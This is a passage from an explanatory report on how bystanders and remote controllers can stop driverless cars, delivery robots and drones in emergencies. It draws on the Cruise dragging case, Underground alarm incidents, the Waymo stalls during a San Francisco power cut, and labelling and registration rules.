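A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. The car stopped the second time only because her body was holding back one of its wheels, and Koopman writes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Consistent with Koopman and Widen's argument, a search for broken parts would have missed the danger, because the car was carrying out a safety manoeuvre in a situation its designers had not provided for.

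The investigators and Koopman differ over the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But it also calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her completely if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane. Koopman adds that the car had been accelerating towards her while she was still crossing that lane. They do not differ over the dragging, as Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

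The car was already moving when the remote staff connected. One of them saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps. A bystander's call alerted the emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and Koopman finds no indication that Cruise or its contractors called them. Rescuers arrived within eight minutes. They used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car in place until they had freed the woman. She survived with severe injuries.

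No outside stop button could have prevented the second movement, because nobody can react in a twentieth of a second. During the seven seconds of dragging, a bystander would have had to understand what was happening and run alongside the car to press the button. A latching button would have been more useful afterwards, because the rescuers could have locked the car in place themselves instead of relying on a contractor in another state.

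### Keeping a machine halted until someone has looked

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The company told NHTSA that after a collision a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation as one way the car could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman's longer paper recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath the car, is known.

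This seems to conflict with the case for clearing the road quickly. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged a design that moved off so soon. The two aims are compatible if a car gets out of the way unless it may have hit someone, in which case it should stay where it is until a human has checked.

Waiting causes little disruption if the check is quick. Suppose a fleet's cars have 1,000 harmless bumps with cones, kerbs and rubbish bins, and each time the car waits 30 seconds for a remote employee to look. Together they would block a lane for a little over eight hours, spread across a city and perhaps several years. That is a small harm compared with dragging one person. But if the radio link is down, a car may have to wait much longer, and it could delay the ambulance coming to help.

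The person who checks must also be able to see the right place. The first clip that Cruise's car sent to its remote staff lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. Cameras can also miss what is under a car, as in KitKat's case. Remote staff therefore need the footage from before the halt and someone at the scene who can look underneath.

The same rule would suit the robot that has pinned a woman's wheelchair against a lamp post. It should stop pushing as soon as it detects contact, then stay still and apply no pressure until a controller has seen which way it can move without hurting her further.

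When someone is under a driverless car, a bystander should ring the emergency services first and tell them the car has no driver. If there is a stop button, she should press it and leave it pressed. If she can reach the remote staff, she should then tell them to keep the car still until the rescuers say it can move.

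## Finding out who controls a machine and how to reach them

A bystander who wants to tell a driverless car's remote staff to keep it still must first find out who they are and how to reach them. In 2010 a group of British experts in technology, law and the arts drafted five principles of robotics, the fifth of which deals with this problem. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) gives two versions of it. The version for a general audience is "It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot." The semi-legal version refers to "the person with legal responsibility".

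The group reasoned that a robot is a tool and can never be legally responsible, so a human will be to blame when it causes damage. They considered two existing models for finding that human. Britain's vehicle licensing agency, the DVLA, records a registered keeper for each car, whereas at the time nobody had to register as the owner of a dog or cat. They preferred the car model because people would want to stop a harmful robot and might also want compensation from whoever was responsible.

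They suggested that a licence and register could cover every robot, or only those whose ownership isn't obvious, such as a robot that roams outside a house or works in a school. Alternatively, each robot could come with a searchable online licence that names its maker and the person who acquired it. They left the choice to further debate. Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020), by the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, later proposed licence plates for robots in public places and access to a database of their owners and operators.

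### Liable in law or able to act

Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, supports the general direction of the principles but objects that they mix legal duties with ethical demands, so readers may think they can choose whether to follow a rule that the law already enforces. He also objects that the principles miss the chance to set a higher standard than the law. He thinks the fifth principle merely restates the law, which already determines who is liable. He also doubts that only one person is liable, because a robot's user, seller and manufacturer can all be responsible at once.

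A company can be liable without a register, but in the version for a general audience, people should also be able to find out who the company is. A company may be legally liable for a robot even when the people who meet it in the street have no idea whose it is, as happened to the councillors in Glendale. A duty to label or register robots would let people find out.

His doubt about "the person" matters more in an emergency, because the people who are liable may have no way to back the robot away from the woman in the pinned wheelchair. A register that lists only the liable company might not help her in the first minute, although it would help her lawyer with a claim for her injuries.

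Delivery robot rules in Auburn, Washington, distinguish the party responsible for a robot's traffic offences from its operator. According to the City of Auburn, the company's registered agent is responsible for the offences, at $200 each, while the telephone number on the robot must reach the operator.

### What a bystander can see and do

Designers can identify a machine's controller in several ways. The entries in this table mostly depend on what each method requires a person to do.

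| Method | What the bystander sees | What she does next | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed name and telephone number | A label or plate | Dials the number | She has no phone, can't read the label or gets no answer |
| Vehicle number | A plate or painted code | Quotes it to someone who knows the operator | It doesn't show whom to call |
| QR code | A square pattern | Scans it and follows the link | She is too far away, it is dark or she has no data connection |
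| Speaker and microphone | A call button or grille | Talks to the controller | The street is noisy, she is deaf or the robot has lost its radio link |
| Light or display | A flashing light or a message | Follows the instructions | The sun is too bright, the battery is flat or the computer has crashed |
| Public register | The vehicle number | Looks the number up online | It takes too long, or the register withholds the contact details |
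| Radio broadcast | Nothing, without a phone | Opens an app | She has no app, or the broadcast includes no way to contact anyone |

Every method except the intercom and a display that gives instructions directly needs a second device, usually a phone. A person whose arms the robot has trapped can't use a phone, and many children don't carry one. Methods that need a second device therefore work best when another bystander is free to make the call.

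### Printed details on delivery robots

Several American states require printed contact details on delivery robots, but they differ on whose details to show. The Louisiana Legislature's *Personal delivery device equipment* (2021) requires each robot to have a marker that "clearly states the name and contact information of the owner" and shows a number specific to that robot. Louisiana amended other parts of its delivery-robot law in May 2026, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest ACT 437 (HB 606)* (2026), but left the marker rule unchanged. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1226. Equipment* also requires the owner's details.

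The Iowa Legislature's *321O.6 Equipment* requires the name and contact information of the business that operates a delivery robot. The Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2024) requires a marker that identifies the operator. The Maryland Statutes (2022) require a visible means of identifying the operator and, if the operator acts for a company, contact information. A bill that the Kentucky Legislature (2026) received in February would require the operating business's contact information.

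In an emergency the operator's details are more useful than the owner's, because a finance company could own a robot that another firm runs. Florida comes closest to naming someone who can act, because the operator there must be actively controlling or monitoring the robot whenever it is on a pavement or crossing. But "contact information" could still mean a head office's postal address. The marker rules in Arizona, Louisiana, Iowa and Florida don't require a telephone number, set a size for the lettering or oblige anyone to answer.

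Some cities are stricter. Auburn requires a telephone number and an email address on each robot, and the operator must "actively monitor the phone number and email continuously while any unit is deployed". The Los Angeles transport department asks for a toll-free number, an email address and a "readily visible" identifier in its *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (LADOT, 2021). Operators must also give bystanders a way to report safety problems and have a contact person available around the clock for emergency removals. The city was still using a framework based on these rules in September 2025 (City of Los Angeles, 2025).

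The word "removals" suggests that the officials were thinking of robots that block the way or break down, which are also the main subject of both cities' rules. Auburn gives an operator an hour to retrieve a robot that creates a hazard. That may be acceptable if the robot is stranded on a pavement, but it is far too long if somebody is trapped under it. There is a separate problem of how quickly a controller can act once someone answers the call.

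Los Angeles also requires each robot to have a sign with raised characters and Braille, so that blind people can identify it and report it. They have to touch the robot to read the sign, which they can do when it is blocking the pavement but not when it is driving past. Auburn requires operators to send the state's Department of Services for the Blind a picture of the robot, their telephone number and a summary of the rules at least once a year. Operators must also either send residents the same information or hold public events. A blind person who has saved the number doesn't have to find it on the robot.

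### Vehicle numbers and registers

A caller also has to tell the controller which robot she means. The company's software may show dozens of robots in the same district, and a caller who doesn't know the area may struggle to describe where she is. If she gives the robot's number, the controller can find it on the map immediately.

A name can also identify a machine. Each Serve Robotics robot in Chicago has one, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* identified a Serve robot that drove through the side of a bus shelter in March 2026 as "Nasir". A short name is easier to remember and say over the phone than a long serial number, at least for people who speak the language. But it works only if no two robots share it, and it doesn't reveal the operator to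 someone who has never heard of Serve.

A public register could link the number to the operator, but a bystander would have to find the register's website, type in the number and then make a call. Under the DVLA's register, the model Boden and colleagues preferred, a member of the public has to apply for a keeper's details and show reasonable cause. That procedure suits someone seeking compensation afterwards, but it is too slow for an emergency.

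Emergency call handlers could make better use of a register. A passer-by could ring the usual emergency number and read out the robot's code, and the call handler could connect the caller to its controller on a direct line. Maryland already collects some of the information this would need. According to MDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices*, the state's transport department publishes operators' emergency response plans for local emergency agencies, including one from Starship for Towson University. The plans have to cover how to disable a robot to protect the public, so firefighters who had read them would know how to stop one without waiting for the company.

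### QR codes and intercoms on robotaxis

The Waymo taxi that killed the cat KitKat had a QR code that led to a webpage with contact information. As a rule of thumb, a phone can scan a QR code from about ten times the code's width, so a 10-centimetre code works from about a metre away, and a code would have to be half a metre wide to work from 5 metres. To scan a code of ordinary size, a bystander must stand right beside a car that may drive off.

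A better QR code would contain the telephone number itself, so that the user's phone could offer to dial it without loading a webpage. The company could also give each car its own code, with a link that identifies the car and opens in the user's language. Anyone can stick a false code over either kind, and people can't tell the real one from the false one by looking, so the number should also appear in ordinary digits.

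An intercom is simpler for the person in trouble. Passenger lifts in Europe must have a two-way voice link to a rescue service, so somebody stuck between floors can press one button and talk without knowing who runs the lift or where it is. A similar button on the outside of a robotaxi would let someone beside the car talk to its controller, who would know at once which car was calling.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in 2024, requires driverless cars to have a two-way voice device from July 2026 so that emergency officials near a car can talk to a remote operator. Manufacturers must also staff a dedicated telephone line for those officials. The law does not give bystanders access to either, although they are usually there first. Opening the voice device to everyone would bring more nuisance calls, but a company could use the car's cameras to identify urgent calls and answer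 them first, such as when a person is lying in front of the car.

Noise and hearing loss can make an intercom hard to hear, so a display should show that a human has answered and repeat the main instructions in text. A printed notice is still needed because the display goes dark when the power fails. The display also shouldn't depend on the robot detecting an emergency, because a robot that has mistaken a wheelchair for an ordinary obstacle won't detect one.

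### What drones broadcast

Nobody can read a label on a drone 50 metres overhead, so American and European rules require most drones to broadcast an identifier by radio. Under the American system, Remote ID, a drone with built-in equipment broadcasts its identifier, position, altitude, speed, emergency status, the time and the location of its control station, according to *Standard Remote ID Drones* from the FAA, the country's aviation regulator. An older drone can carry an add-on module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's location. The pilot of a drone with an add-on module must be able to see it throughout the flight, according to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*.

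According to the FAA's *Remote ID Talking Points* (2024), the rule applies to any drone that needs FAA registration, which for recreational flying means one heavier than 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams). A drone without the equipment can fly in areas that the FAA has recognised for the purpose.

Most phones within range can receive the signal with a suitable app, according to *UAS Remote Identification FAQs* (2024). The broadcast includes no name, address or telephone number, and only the FAA and authorised law-enforcement and national-security officials can match the identifier to the registration database. A person worried about a drone above a playground can therefore learn the location of its control station or take-off point, but not who is flying it or how to ring them.

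If a drone's pilot is standing 300 metres away, a bystander walking briskly needs more than three minutes to reach them. A delivery company's controllers may be in another city, so knowing their position wouldn't help her. She would have to call the police, who can ask the FAA for the owner's identity.

The EU's system leaves her in much the same position. Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires a broadcast that ordinary mobile devices can receive, with the operator's registration number and the location of the pilot or, if that isn't available, of the take-off point. The requirement has applied to most drones with an EU class label since January 2024. National authorities keep the registers that link the number to a name.

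The NBAA, which represents business aviation in the United States, supported identification in general but objected to the American system letting the public see where an operator is, as AIN's *NBAA* (2021) reported. The objection has some merit for a hobbyist alone in a field, since an angry stranger could use the location to find her.

The delivery company Wing prefers to share the information over the internet. Wing's *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers* argues that anyone with a phone or web browser could then look up a drone's position and an identifier similar to a licence plate, without seeing its whole flight history. Wing has a commercial interest in keeping those histories private. Its proposal would make the lookup easier, but a bystander would still have no phone number for whoever controls the drone.

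Both sides could have what they want if the broadcast included a relay number. A caller would reach the pilot or the company's control room without learning anybody's name or location. Hobbyists would need some organisation to run the relay, and a pilot busy with a drone in trouble may not answer. But a company with a staffed control room could easily add the number.

### Controllers who stay with the machine

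Some rules avoid the problem by keeping a responsible person close to the robot. San Francisco Public Works requires a human operator to stay within 30 feet (about 9 metres) of a delivery robot throughout testing. The operator could reach it in six seconds at a brisk walk.

San Mateo County, just to the south, applies a similar idea to mobile robots in businesses that serve the public in its unincorporated areas. An ordinance that took effect on 29 October 2026 requires at least one trained supervisor to be on the premises whenever a robot is working among customers, according to National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!*. The business must also submit a plan for shutting the robot down by hand in an emergency and keep a public log of complaints.

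If a robot traps a customer's foot, the customer can shout to the supervisor, provided the supervisor is within earshot. On a busy pavement, people may not realise that the person walking 9 metres behind a robot is in charge of it. Giving that person a bright vest would solve this. But like the hold-to-run control, this arrangement needs one person for each robot, so it doesn't suit a fleet spread across a city.

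### A notice that works in an emergency

For a robot without an attendant, a printed notice is the best starting point because it needs no power and works even when the software has failed. American railway crossings offer a good model. Federal rules require a blue sign with a phone number, an explanation of what the phone number is for, and the crossing's identification number. A driver whose car has stalled on the tracks can call and read out the identification number, so the person who answers knows which trains to stop.

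People should be able to read the notice without going near the machine. British drivers must be able to read a number plate, with characters 79 millimetres high, from 20 metres away. By the same ratio, someone who just meets that standard could read digits 20 millimetres high from 5 metres. Digits 30 millimetres high would leave a margin for dusk, rain and poorer eyesight. An eleven-digit telephone number at that size is about 25 centimetres long, which fits on any side of a Starship robot. A car's notice should be readable from at least 10 metres, so its digits should be twice as tall.

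The notice has to appear on every side of the machine. If a robot has pinned a woman in a wheelchair with its front pressed against her, nobody can read a notice on the front. The notice should also be well above the wheels, where mud won't cover it.

Each company should print just one telephone number, and someone must answer it whenever any of the company's robots is out. Separate numbers for customers, complaints and emergencies would force a frightened person to choose. A single number for all the companies in a city would be better, because people could learn it in advance, but somebody would have to transfer each call to the right control room. A shared number seems feasible, since Los Angeles already requires operators to connect their systems to 311, the city's line for non-emergency requests.

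The robot's identifier belongs directly below the telephone number, in digits of the same size. Four digits are enough for ten thousand robots. The rest of the notice should be short enough to take in at a glance:

> **EMERGENCY**
> Press the red button.
> If anyone is hurt, call 911 first.
> Then call 800 555 0100, day or night. Say "Robot 4172".
> Stay out of the robot's path and stay on the line.

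The telephone number here is fictional, and a robot without a stop button would need a different first line. The instruction to stay on the phone matters because the controller may need someone to look where the cameras can't see. Pictures of a button, a phone and a person standing clear would help people who can't read the text. The notice shouldn't encourage people to pull or lift the robot, because that could hurt a trapped person further.

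Even a well-designed notice helps only if people look at it. In a 1977 experiment, Dorris and Purswell gave 100 students a hammer with a warning label, and none of them noticed the label. Unlike those students, someone trying to stop a robot has a reason to look for information, but under stress they may look only at the person it has trapped.

We can't tell from complaint figures whether existing notices work. In Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, the official who runs Santa Monica's delivery-robot programme says complaints to the city are infrequent. The city's only operator, Coco, has 50 to 100 robots there. The robots may cause little trouble, but people may also be complaining directly to Coco, or giving up because they can't find out whom to tell.

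Researchers could test this directly at little cost by parking a robot on a pavement, telling passers-by that it has trapped someone's foot, and timing how long they take to start dialling the right number. They should repeat the test at night and include people with poor eyesight and people who don't read the local language. Half the participants could see the operator's current label and the other half the notice above. If people take half a minute longer with the current label, larger digits would save more time than most improvements to the control room.

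## From a call for help to a stop by the controller

After someone calls the right number, the robot keeps pushing the wheelchair against the lamp post until somebody in a control room has understood the problem and sent a command. A relayed stop takes six steps. The times in this table are assumptions for a well-run control room on a quiet day.

| Step | Assumed time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
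| The call connects | 15 s | The controller is on another call, or the phone has no signal |
| The controller identifies the machine | 5 s | The caller can't give a number, or the controller looks at the wrong machine |
| The controller understands the danger | 20 s | Noise drowns out the caller, or the problem sounds like a familiar fault |
| The controller decides | 5 s | An employee waits for a manager's permission |
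| The controller sends the command | 1 s | The radio link is down, or the software has no such command |
| The controller tells the caller | 5 s | The controller is busy with the machine and says nothing |

On these figures, the robot receives the stop command 46 seconds after the caller finishes dialling, while a bystander beside a button might need two seconds to press it. Every step also has to work. If each of the first five steps succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds only about 77% of the time.

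A small robot on level ground is safe to halt, so the controller can save time by halting it as soon as she knows which one it is and asking questions afterwards. This cuts the delay from 46 seconds to 21, or to 16 if the call comes through an intercom on the robot, because she then knows immediately which robot it is. The designer could also make the robot halt whenever anyone presses the intercom button, which would turn the relayed stop into an open-access stop with a voice link. With a drone or a chemical reactor, however, the controller has to understand the danger before she acts.

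### How a train's passenger alarm works

London Underground trains have for years combined both approaches in one alarm handle. If a passenger pulls it while any part of the train is at a platform, the emergency brake comes on. Between stations, the handle only alerts the driver, and the train continues automatically to the next station. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains that staff can best deal with an emergency on a train when it is in a station. On many newer main-line trains, the driver can hold off the brake long enough to choose a better stopping place, such as the far side of a tunnel.

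The same handle is therefore an open-access stop at a platform and a request for help in a tunnel. The designers have already decided which applies in each place, so passengers don't have to work out which they need.

The alarm also sounds in the driver's cab. The driver presses one button to acknowledge it and another to open a voice link called talkback, which switches on every loudspeaker and microphone in the carriage where someone pulled the handle. Apart from malicious alarms, most calls concern one carriage, such as when a passenger has fallen ill or the doors have closed between a parent and a child.

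### Holland Park, 2013

At about 6.35 p.m. on 25 August 2013, a crowded train began to leave Holland Park station with smoke coming from a faulty motor under its sixth carriage. A passenger pulled the alarm, and the train stopped after about five metres with its front end in the tunnel. The passengers then needed someone to open the doors, which only staff could do.

The driver opened talkback and asked what was wrong. Passengers reportedly shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were shouting about a fight. His camera display then showed a man on the platform pulling at the doors, and the driver took him for someone trying to join in. Opening the doors would have been a mistake if there had been a fight.

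The driver called the line controller 47 seconds after the train stopped, said he was going to investigate, and left the cab without his handheld radio. He returned about two minutes later. While he was away, the controllers could see on live video that passengers were climbing out between the carriages, and they repeatedly tried to call him.

Passengers pulled seven alarms in just under three minutes. The driver heard the sound return to full volume several times but thought a single alarm was repeating. A screen on the other side of the cab listed the carriages, but he did not look at it again. Talkback reached only one carriage at a time. Pressing the button switched it to the carriage with the latest alarm, without showing the driver which carriage that was. He believed he had spoken to the whole train. One passenger who heard nothing feared that something had happened to the driver.

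The controllers could have prevented all this by telling the driver to wait at Holland Park with the doors open. RAIB found that they had 73 seconds to do so after staff at the previous station reported a burning smell. The report came in during a change of shift. The incoming controller took the call while his colleague was still in charge of the line, and the train left before anyone had told the driver.

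### Clapham Common, 2023

Almost ten years later, on 5 May 2023, smoke and a burning smell entered a train at Clapham Common. A passenger pulled the alarm as the train was leaving, and it stopped with two of its six carriages in the tunnel. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) describes failures at nearly every step that followed.

The driver called the service controller, who was dealing with another incident and did not answer. The passengers were hard to understand over talkback. The driver heard something about smoke and assumed this was "brake dust", the staff's name for a harmless smell that passengers on this line reported every week. The cab had a "mayday" button that moved a call to the front of the controller's queue, but the driver did not press it because the fault seemed routine.

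The driver couldn't open the doors at the platform without also opening those in the tunnel, where people might have stepped out beside the live rails. A station assistant on the platform could have opened the doors there one set at a time, with valves on the outside of the train. The rule book allowed this in an emergency without anyone's permission. The assistant apparently did not know that, and other staff told the investigators that they always needed permission.

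At 5:44:59, the assistant radioed the station manager for permission to open the doors. The manager was upstairs closing the station gates and heard only part of the message. About nine seconds later, passengers started leaving through the doors between the carriages, and about twenty seconds after that, someone on the platform broke a window. The assistant called three more times without getting an answer. At 5:47:20, a control room staff member told the assistant to open the doors, and the assistant started immediately. The assistant had waited 2 minutes and 21 seconds for permission. Without that wait, the doors might have started to open before anyone broke a window.

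| After the train stopped | Holland Park | Clapham Common |
|---|---|---|
| First passenger climbs out | about 1 min 40 s | about 2 min 25 s |
| First doors open | about 3 min | about 4 min 40 s |
| First announcement to the whole train | none before the doors opened | after about 4 min 30 s |
| Passengers who got out by themselves | about 13 | about 100 of 500 |

Neither train was on fire. RAIB concluded that fire posed virtually no risk to the passengers at Holland Park, but that they could have fallen onto the track while climbing out. A few people at Clapham Common reported minor injuries. The platform there is 3.7 metres wide with a track on each side, and another train happened to be standing on the far side, so nobody could fall onto that track.

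The halt also left a second train, behind the one at Clapham Common, standing without power for around forty minutes with 500 to 600 passengers on board. Perez calls a stop on the railway a "networked stop" because one halt can spread to other trains. A controller who halts a robotaxi on a narrow street can also hold up other vehicles, though on a smaller scale.

### Why every request needs an answer

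In both incidents somebody was responding while the passengers were climbing out, but the passengers could not know that. People inside a carriage cannot tell whether the driver is calling the control room or has collapsed.

Suppose a passenger who pulls the handle is 95 per cent sure that it works and that someone will act. She also expects that, if someone is acting, she will hear from them within two minutes 98 times out of 100. If she hears nothing in that time, the probability that nobody is acting rises from 5 per cent to about 72 per cent. These numbers are invented, but her reasoning is sound. Climbing out may then seem sensible.

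A controller should therefore acknowledge every request, even before knowing what to do about it. Prompt acknowledgment also helps callers notice when the system has failed. If controllers always answer within ten seconds, a caller who has heard nothing after fifteen knows to try something else, whereas she might wait three minutes if answers sometimes took that long.

Some of the evidence for this comes from crowd research that RAIB cites. Fear can spread in a dense crowd until a credible source tells people what is happening and what to do. The two incidents fit that account, but investigators look into incidents that went wrong, and both the locked doors and the silence frightened the passengers. When a train filled South Kensington station with heavier smoke in November 2013, passengers reportedly stayed calm as they left. Still, an announcement takes almost no effort, and London Underground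 already required drivers, in a leaflet, to make one within 30 seconds of stopping between stations and at least every three minutes after that. At Holland Park and Clapham Common, an announcement within 30 seconds would have come more than a minute before anyone climbed out.

An automatic signal is not enough to show that a person has noticed a call for help. Both trains had a sign beneath the alarm handle that read "driver aware". At Holland Park, the sign came on when the driver acknowledged the alarm. On the type of train at Clapham Common, according to RAIB, it came on when a passenger activated the alarm, so it did not show that the driver had noticed. Most passengers were too far away to see a sign. A robot could light a lamp to confirm that it has sent the request, but it should show that a person has answered only when one has. The answer should also reach everyone in danger, including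 those who did not make the call.

Each new request should get an answer too, because several calls about one machine may mean the danger is spreading. Software can group the calls so that the controller doesn't have to start over with each one, but it should show how many people have called and from where.

London Underground was slow to apply what it learned from Holland Park. It added the incident to drivers' annual refresher training, then dropped it in 2016 when it cut the course from four days to one. The driver at Clapham Common had never heard of the Holland Park incident. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* lists the recommendation to review the alarm's design as implemented, although London Underground's review proposed no further action. After the second incident, RAIB's chief inspector, Andrew Hall, said that passengers who got neither information nor visible help had "turned to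 desperate measures". Two of the three new recommendations, one on procedures and training and the other on risk assessment, were still open in April 2025, according to the rail regulator's letter *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025).

### Calls from inside and outside a robotaxi

A robotaxi passenger usually has two controls. In a Waymo, one button tells the car to pull over, and another connects the passenger to a support worker. The pull-over button doesn't need a human to respond, so it skips most of the steps between a call for help and a stop. The car still chooses where to stop, much as an Underground train carries on to the next station. In heavy traffic, stopping may take a while.

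How much a support button helps depends on what the support worker can do. In December 2024 a Waymo robotaxi kept circling a car park in Scottsdale, Arizona, with Mike Johns inside, while he spoke to a support worker on the phone. Waymo said he was delayed by just over five minutes. He was in no great danger, but the same delay could be dangerous for a passenger who had smelled smoke.

Remote staff can advise a car or command it. Waymo's staff mostly advise. The car's software sends a question, someone answers, and the software continues driving. This avoids steering a car over a radio link that may lag, but it relies on the software detecting that it needs help, and software that has misread the scene may never send a request. Someone who can see a child behind the car needs to reach a controller who can send a stop command that overrides the software's assessment of the road. Even that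 may come too late. In the Cruise collision, the remote staff connected only after the car had started dragging the woman.

Firefighters and police officers often want a car to move, so they need a different command. California's Assembly Bill 1777 requires a voice device and a staffed telephone line for emergency officials, and it also lets them send a company an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Two minutes is quick enough to keep cars away from a fire that crews are still driving to, but slow when a car has already stopped on a hose.

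An order to the fleet may not clear the street. A car that has stopped because it can't interpret the scene may be unable to carry out the order, and in that case somebody has to answer the telephone.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began to stop in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

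Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

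Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but does not mention how many cars got stuck. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, put the number at more than 1,500 in its account of a March 2026 public hearing. If all of them had stalled at a dark signal, about one attempted crossing in six would have failed. The true share was probably lower, because some cars were stuck behind others.

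People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two themselves. A stationary car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Other cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials complained that Waymo had been slow to respond to emergency crews and other city staff, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo apologised and acknowledged that the surge had also delayed answers on its emergency hotline.

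These figures come mainly from city officials, who are in a dispute with Waymo. Waymo could easily have published better figures, but at the hearing its representatives declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it had for each remote operator. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can judge whether it had too few staff or whether no reasonable number would have been enough.

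### Why so many calls arrive at once

Control rooms usually plan for faults that happen independently. One robotaxi encounters a badly parked lorry, another a fallen branch, and their requests for help arrive at different times. But a power cut causes hundreds of cars to send the same request within minutes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people answer questions for 1,000 cars. Each answer takes a minute, so they can handle 300 questions an hour. On an ordinary day each car asks one question every ten hours, which makes 100 an hour in total. Random variation would rarely push that above 130, so five people look like more than enough.

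Suppose the traffic lights then go out. Each car reaches a dark junction every five minutes and requests confirmation at one in ten, so the fleet starts sending 1,200 requests an hour. The queue grows until only about 250 cars are still driving, and these send 300 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 750 or so are stopped in the street, and each waits about two and a half hours for an answer. The company would need at least 20 people to keep up, four times as many as it has.

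The same event can also damage the links that the staff rely on. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Extra staff don't help if they can't connect to the car. People outside also start calling about the stranded cars, so the emergency line and the queue of questions get busy at the same time.

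Stranded robotaxis can block one another, as Smith noticed in pictures from that Saturday. Staff who handle requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to move while it is still blocked, when they should first move the car in front of it. Someone in the control room needs to be able to see the whole street and have the authority to change the order.

Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and sent the whole fleet one instruction to pull over and park, which replaced hundreds of separate answers. It then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. If Waymo had given the instruction as soon as the queue began to grow, more cars could have followed it because fewer would have been stuck.

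Waymo's longer-term remedy is to tell the cars when there is a power cut, so that they can cross dark junctions while sending fewer questions to staff. This addresses the cause of the overload better than hiring more staff would. But the questions were a safety check, and with fewer of them the cars' own judgement has to be more reliable. Waymo hasn't published evidence that the cars judge these junctions well enough alone. It also told the hearing that it was giving its hotline staff more training and creating a system for sorting problems by urgency.

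The next common cause may be an earthquake rather than a power cut. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman, who thinks regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with one. Cars would need to do more than recognize that the lights are out, because rubble could block the roads and the mobile network might fail completely. A company could test whether its cars can cope by disconnecting part of its fleet from the remote staff on a closed course and counting how many cars get out of the way by themselves.

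### What the controller needs

Companies should have enough staff for the worst plausible hour, but none will pay 20 people to sit idle in case of a power cut, so each should at least reserve some staff for calls from people. Someone ringing about a trapped leg can't wait an extra minute while staff help a car through a junction where the traffic lights are out. Priority should not depend on the caller choosing the right button, because the driver at Clapham Common had a priority button and did not realise it was needed.

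The controller also needs to see the scene, but a camera is useful only if someone is assigned to watch it and can act on what they see. The video link from Clapham Common to the control room had broken down, so control room staff did not learn that passengers were climbing out until the driver told them. RAIB doubted that a working link would have kept passengers from climbing out, partly because no procedure required anyone to look. At Holland Park the controllers did look, but they could not reach the driver to tell him what they saw.

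Whoever answers the call should have the authority to halt the machine without asking anyone. The assistant at Clapham Common had that authority under the rule book, but had come to believe otherwise after years of asking permission in routine cases. A company should therefore train its staff to stop the machine themselves and have them practise on awkward cases, with a noisy caller and a manager who doesn't pick up. Requiring a second person's approval makes more sense for a restart, because a mistaken restart can crush someone, while an unnecessary halt usually wastes a few minutes.

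Finally, the stop command has to reach the system. Luckcuck and colleagues want remote control as a backup and treat the communication link as part of the system, so they think its developers should show that the link is adequately safe too. On a hazardous site such as a nuclear plant, the operator can often install the radio equipment, but a robotaxi company usually rents its link from a mobile network and shares it with the network's other customers.

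The company can still test the link. Staff could send stop commands to cars in tunnels, between tall buildings and outside a full stadium, and record how long each car takes to react. The slowest results matter more than the average. If 99 commands arrive in a fifth of a second and one takes 30 seconds, the average is half a second, but the company can't promise a stop within half a second. The company should also check that a car detects when the link is lost, because it then has to manage alone.

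### When nobody answers

Even a company with a well-staffed control room can miss a call, so the machine needs a fallback that doesn't depend on a person. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for each task, either another task that recovers safely from the failure or a move to a state in which the robot can do no harm.

A delivery robot's fallback is to halt and stop pressing against anything as soon as someone calls for help. If nobody answers within ten seconds, the robot should pass the call to a second control room, preferably in another city and on another network. It should also use its loudspeaker and display to tell people nearby that nobody has answered yet and that they should ring the emergency services. A recording that keeps thanking them for waiting would be worse than silence, because they might keep waiting instead of ringing.

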